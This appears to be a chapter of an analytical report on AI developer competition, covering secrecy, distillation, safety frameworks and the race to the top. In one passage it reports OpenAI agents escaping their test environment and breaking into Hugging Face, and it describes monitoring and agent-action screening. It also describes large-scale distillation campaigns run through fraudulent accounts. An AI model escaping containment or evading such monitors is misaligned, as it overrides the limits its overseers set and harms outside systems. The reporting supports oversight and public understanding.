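The political spending follows the method that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, used in 2024. Fairshake built a large fund to frighten opponents and backed likely winners to look unbeatable. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Unlike the cryptocurrency industry, which mostly wanted the same laws, AI developers are divided over regulation. OpenAI's president and investors paid to elect people who would regulate AI lightly, while Anthropic wants governments to be able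 to block the release of a dangerous model.

Anthropic's $40 million equals about five hours of its third-quarter revenue, so it is weak evidence of how strongly the company holds that view. The disagreement matters more than the amount. Two companies can quarrel over advertisements and still agree on a safety test, but a binding rule for all developers would have to pass Congress, where their money has been supporting opposite sides.

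## From open publication to secrecy

Developers pay so much for one another's researchers partly because they no longer publish what those researchers know. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model. OpenAI built its generative pre-trained transformer (GPT) models on it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's founders expected it to become less open. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to share less as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being he favored sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup." In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned publicly that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional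 publishing in the future."

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text convincingly, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a paper and the smallest version, then released larger versions in May, August and November while it watched for misuse. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which had taken roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had withheld the trained parameters but had described its method well enough for others to repeat the work. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

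In 2020 OpenAI still described GPT-3 in detail. Its paper gave the number of parameters (175 billion), layers (96) and training tokens (300 billion), and listed the five sources of the training text and how heavily OpenAI had used each. But OpenAI did not release the parameters themselves, and instead sold access to the model.

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. One chart showed prediction error falling as compute increased, but OpenAI had rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equaled 1, which hid how much compute it had used. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for now, and that safety would matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

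### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reprints a current researcher's comment: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a former researcher said the company now cared more about products than about publishing for the public good.

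DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

These accounts come from unnamed current and former staff, so it is hard to know how often this happened. The six-month embargo is the milder restriction because outsiders eventually get the paper, although competitors may have worked out many of the ideas themselves by then. But if a company publishes only the comparisons it wins, readers get a false picture and have no way to correct it.

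### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is the best long-running measure of what developers disclose. It awards one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about how they built their flagship models (including data and compute), the models themselves (including abilities and risks), and the models' use and effects after release. The table shows the companies most relevant here.

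| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The drop in the average score overstates how much disclosure declined. Wan and colleagues revised the 100 indicators in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all of which scored below average. Companies also score higher when they prepare their own reports, and in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Google's and Amazon's scores barely changed, but Meta's fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, disclosed its training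 compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, xAI shared nothing about its data, its models' risks, or how it reduces those risks.

IBM scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest score in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly all the information the index covers and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and according to the index, such companies earn about five times as many points as the rest for describing how they built their models. Their customers probably ask more questions. IBM also isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it has fewer secrets that OpenAI or Google would want. The five frontier companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum,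 an industry safety body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

### Hidden reasoning and hidden models

The index barely covers two newer kinds of secrecy. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning that o1 wrote out before each answer. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of deception. Four months later, DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. Google and Anthropic also showed raw reasoning for a time, then switched to summaries in 2025.

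Developers also use some models only internally, at least for a time, so judging progress from public models alone can be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump in otherwise steady progress, but that including its internal models makes a lasting acceleration much harder to deny.

Those internal results became public through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.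 Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is better than an audit with undisclosed redactions, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment.

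### What Anthropic proposed to measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly publish measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its compute. It gave Anthropic's own figures as a first example. Outsiders could not have worked out any of these figures from the company's products.

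Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). It collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and wasn't fully autonomous in any part measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened every action they took and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions.

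In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 percent. Soni reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

The figures are useful but easy to overinterpret. Anthropic decides when Claude "leads" a project, and a single week may not be typical. The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many harmful ones got through. A low count could mean that the agents behaved well or that the screening system missed most problems. Compute is the most promising of the three for outside checking, because chips and electricity leave records. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable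 inputs."

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is a model's average prediction error after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and noted that developers rarely share such data. Kaplan was also lead author of the 2020 paper that published OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss and the compute used. The new records cover only pretraining, so they leave out the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress.

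### How distillation works

Even if a developer publishes nothing about its models, it has to let customers use them, and a competitor can learn from the answers. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at fixing bugs can write thousands of programming problems, send them to a stronger model, run the code that comes back, and discard whatever doesn't work. It can then train its own model on the remaining problems and answers, which lets it avoid most of the trial and error that the first developer went through.

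A stronger model's raw reasoning is especially valuable for training a weaker one, because the weaker model can learn each step as well as the result. A company can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts or to write new practice tasks.

Distillation is legal and common when a company uses its own models, and developers often make small, cheap models this way. The dispute is about using someone else's models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.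 When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. On September 8 the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic has separately named seven developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. At the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

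China's Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

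The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees. But that doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts. The accusation of a double standard is stronger, since American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

It is much less clear how far distillation explains Chinese progress. Anthropic says that progress depends on it "in significant part," but its evidence covers the number of exchanges, not their effect on the finished models. The numbers are large enough to matter. In 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved several small models by training them on only about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are 16 times as many, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports limits on chip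 exports to China and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

At least one Chinese developer, ByteDance, reportedly chose not to distill competitors' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026).

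### Contracts and closed accounts

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks them or sue for breach of contract. Neither remedy helps much against a company in another country that buys access through a reseller under a false name. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who buys a collection of other people's conversations with Claude may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases much harder to stop than direct attacks.

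American developers have cut one another off too. In June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced the start-up's direct access to Claude. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan told TechCrunch. Wired reported that Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access in August. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tool before GPT-5's release, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was standard practice. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

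That exception matters because companies learn a good deal about how safe a competitor's models are by testing them. But if testing requires the competitor's permission, the competitor can withdraw it. Windsurf's case is more worrying for ordinary customers because the company lost access over who might buy it.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers usually cite competition, theft and misuse together, though each justifies withholding different things. Misuse is a good reason to withhold the parameters of a model that can break into computers, or details of how to get around its safeguards. But people can misuse a chatbot without knowing its size or how much electricity its training used. Theft justifies guarding the parameters, because a thief who copies them has the whole model. It also justifies hiding a model's raw reasoning from anyone who would use it to train another model, although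 this protects revenue at least as much as it protects the public.

Commercial advantage is the main reason for this secrecy. Details of data and training would save a competitor money. It is also hard to see how fear of theft or misuse could justify suppressing a paper that made Gemini look bad. Lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold details of their data. A company that lists the books in its training set gives their authors evidence, and Anthropic settled one case over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

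Sometimes the motives for secrecy can't be separated. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This protects Anthropic's lead, but it is also a reasonable precaution given the company's view that the whole field is moving too fast.

### The cost to researchers and the public

Scientists who study a closed model depend on its owner to keep it running. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. The shutdown would have prevented anyone from repeating those experiments. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers through a special program.

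Test scores are also harder to interpret, because no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, according to Wan and colleagues.

Secrecy also undermines promises about safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025 and published a six-page summary of its testing three weeks later. According to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers said this broke a commitment Google had made at an international summit, and complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in the tests. Google DeepMind denied breaking the commitment. The two sides would have had less to dispute if Google had published who tested the model and when.

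More disclosure doesn't always resolve questions about risk. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automated AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on that risk. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey. METR could see this weakness because Anthropic had described its argument and METR had already seen some of the unpublished evidence.

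### Why some companies release weights

Open-weight releases are a partial exception to this trend. Outsiders can study such a model's inner workings, adapt it and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. DeepSeek has also published its models' size, architecture and training compute in detail similar to what OpenAI gave for GPT-3. Yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points on the transparency index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's weights, data and training code, but it doesn't sell access to a frontier model.

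Some companies, like Meta, make their money from something other than the model. Zuckerberg also said in 2024 that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's. A cloud company such as Amazon can charge for running an open model, and a chip maker gains from anything that increases demand for computing.

Chinese developers have their own reasons to release models openly. Foreign businesses may not want to send confidential data to a Chinese company, but they can run a downloaded model on their own computers. A free model can also make a little-known company famous. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage when the field is changing quickly, and that openness attracts talented people. In 2016, Sutskever had also argued that openness helps with recruitment.

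A company's reasons for releasing models openly can disappear as its position changes. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in 2026, after spending heavily to catch up. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, so even a company committed to open releases may want a short period of exclusive access. OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, releasing its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 but keeping its best models closed.

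A developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them, and users can train away many of the safeguards. The case for withholding weights therefore gets stronger as models become more dangerous. A company that withholds them for this reason could still publish how much compute it used, what data it trained on and how it tested the model.

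## Safety commitments under competition

Developers that keep their methods secret still make public promises about how they will handle dangerous models. Since 2023 most of these promises have appeared in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with some form of promise to stop if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Each has since made part of that promise depend on what its competitors do.

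### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft before going further. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. As late as May 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

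Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even a hostile state couldn't steal or misuse the model. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish the results.

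An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It does not promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless. In theoretical models of the race, the pressure to cut corners is strongest when competitors are close, and the leading developers are only a few months apart.

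Anthropic made the change mainly because one developer's restraint might not make the world safer. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had been hard to test. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped and that some of the security it might need later was beyond any single company, citing a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

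Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the developers "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case only because it had always talked so much about safety. He blamed the companies for the race because they had not pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some other developers, since Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation.

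Anthropic's argument about lone restraint is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when the company made the promise. By 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming harder to rule out its newest models having crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point approached. However, Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might relax its commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, so the promise was never as absolute as many people thought.

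Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Any company is free to consider pausing, so the new wording adds little.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic said in July that the threshold would not apply if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is close to the February threshold, though the two may use different baselines.

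Anthropic's new policy does give outsiders more information. The company now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some cases outside experts will read the report with almost nothing removed and publish their criticism, but they can't stop a release.

### OpenAI's provision for careless competitors

In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. The framework made no exception for competitors' actions.

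OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and changed some thresholds. Under the 2023 version, a model would reach the critical level in one category if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the compute needed for a task. To reach that level under the 2025 version, a model must either be a superhuman AI researcher or enable progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

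The most controversial change announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerned competitors. If another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, find that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

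The reasoning is that attackers can use the competitor's model instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a competitor blocks only 20 percent. OpenAI could drop to 50 percent, still block more than its competitor, and argue that it had hardly increased the risk because attackers were already using the other model. But that argument holds only while the other model is available. If the competitor fixed its safeguards, attackers would move to OpenAI's model. And if every developer reasoned this way, they would all weaken their safeguards toward the level of the least careful one.

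Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision from Tegmark and others. Zach Stein-Perlman criticizes the framework more broadly in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finding the new version better organized than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the provision, but competitors can also affect its ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. None of the provision's conditions apply when they do this.

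### Google DeepMind's condition

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the framework, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause release or development, or take other precautions. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since precautions protect society only if all the relevant companies take them.

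DeepMind's provision is looser than OpenAI's because DeepMind could cite the absence of similar safeguards elsewhere, while OpenAI has to show that a competitor has released something dangerous.

| Developer | Early promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have stronger safeguards; otherwise "strongly consider pausing" |
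| OpenAI | 2023: no release above medium risk and no further development above high risk | 2025: halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards; may relax requirements after a competitor's unsafe release |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold back a model that reaches a threshold too early, or take other precautions | 2025: may follow the framework only if other developers adopt similar measures |

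### Less time for testing

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came out shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that GPT-4's testers had six months, while some testers of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had relatively little time.

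OpenAI says it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests it can run quickly and automatically. This is partly convincing, because a slightly improved model may not need six months of testing, and a week of automated tests can cover more than a week of manual work. The newspaper's figures also come mostly from unnamed people and measure days of testing rather than effort.

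Anthropic has also had trouble testing its models. Its first framework promised tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In 2026 it wrote that it had supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

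That last problem is probably the best evidence that models are being developed faster than they can be tested, because hiring more testers wouldn't solve it. It is weaker evidence that competition is the cause, since a company with no rivals could also build models faster than biologists can study them, though it would have less to lose by waiting for the results.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

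A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in February and March 2026 showed what can happen when one developer refuses a customer's terms and others don't. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department then cut its use of Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can also keep military contractors from using a company's products. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, Axios reported.

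OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added wording on domestic surveillance. Google has also agreed to let the department use its models. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order.

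Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from obtaining frontier AI. It may have improved the terms a little, since OpenAI would probably have faced less pressure to address surveillance if Anthropic hadn't made it a public issue.

In the end, Anthropic could afford the refusal. Its contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about what the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Claude rose rapidly in Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute. The supply chain label was the greater danger because it could have driven away other customers, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing. A developer that relied on government contracts might have found it much harder to refuse.

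### What it cost to hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability, to selected companies and other organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

The larger cost would be the sales Anthropic gave up, which nobody outside the company can calculate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, while most customers still couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model. But Anthropic kept growing very quickly. It was also short of compute, so it might have struggled to offer the model widely anyway. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months on open-weight models.

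Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he gives no figures there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice.

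Two events played a large part in OpenAI's partial pause in the summer of 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

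OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring. If the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays." It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the activity being monitored. The cost of the pause is harder to estimate. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks, but the pause must have cost far less because the company continued to serve customers and do other research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later company post, reports that OpenAI also saw the pause as a competitive sacrifice.

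Astra's delay seems to have been short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical for hacking and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 16 days after disclosing the pause.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on rules for what safety evidence it should have before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI deserves credit for slowing down when a model approached its most serious threshold, but it had to make up many of the rules as it went along.

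Both companies could tolerate a delay of a few weeks or months. Neither case shows what they would do if safety required them to wait a year.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long responded to the charge that it takes part in a dangerous race by arguing that a successful, careful developer can lead competitors to adopt better safety practices. It calls this strategy a "race to the top." In this account, the developer first shows that a practice is workable. The practice then helps it win employees and customers, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing more of them.

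In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hires say they chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, given how much developers pay for researchers, but Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company. Developers can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries slightly that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, because they know Anthropic wants people who share its values. Competitors may then get a false impression of what researchers want.

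The spread of safety frameworks is a better test because the documents are public. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and wrote that it hoped to give other companies useful inspiration. OpenAI followed three months later and credited existing responsible scaling policies. In its 2025 version, it also acknowledged that two of its new reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria. Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic, though Anthropic describes the gap as "within a few months".

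Anthropic deserves only some of the credit for the spread of safety policies among AI developers. It took the idea from ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR. The British government was asking developers for such policies in 2023, before its AI safety summit. DeepMind published its policy just before another summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to write one. Without Anthropic, governments might well have got much the same policies a little later.

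The frameworks have since become part of the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices met the Californian and European requirements. These laws may be the most lasting effect of Anthropic's example, because a competitor can't drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. But SB 53 mostly requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

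Competitors also copied the exceptions. Anthropic's early policy allowed it to relax its commitments if other developers were less careful, Google DeepMind had a similar condition by February 2025, and OpenAI added its own that April. Developers quickly adopted practices that required little of them, such as publishing a policy and testing for listed dangers. Promises to stop development also spread but were less durable. OpenAI made one in 2023 but has had an exception based on competitors' conduct since 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in 2026.

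A more expensive practice has spread in at least one case. In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. They may have done so because their own models had reached the same level of ability.

### Whether leading speeds up the race

The race to the top works best for a company at the front, because competitors notice it more. But Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field," and the history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports him. OpenAI seems to have rushed the release of ChatGPT because of Anthropic, and Anthropic later followed OpenAI in developing reasoning models.

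Amodei says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to lead. He also thinks that even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate" for AI much smarter than people. If he is right, persuading every developer to copy those practices would do too little good to justify helping them all develop AI faster.

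Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made a harsher version of the objection when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

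Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means hurrying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one, but Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic believed they were doing more or less that. Both could be right if the company's official strategy differs from the reason employees give themselves for working so fast. Coxon's account is good evidence of the mood inside Anthropic, and he gave up his job there to speak out. But he couldn't observe how fast OpenAI and Google would move if Anthropic slowed down.

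The disagreement depends heavily on that question. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 20 percent. If the company's example makes everyone's models safer and cuts the risk by a quarter, the chance falls to 15 percent. If its presence also speeds up the field and raises that risk by a third, the chance returns to 20 percent, cancelling the benefit.

These numbers are invented, but the balance between them has probably shifted against Anthropic. In 2021 it was a small company whose pace OpenAI and Google could largely ignore. It now earns about as much as OpenAI, so competitors have more reason both to copy its safety practices and to keep up with its releases. The pressure to keep up returns with every new model, while a filter or policy only has to be copied once.

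## Technical cooperation between competitors

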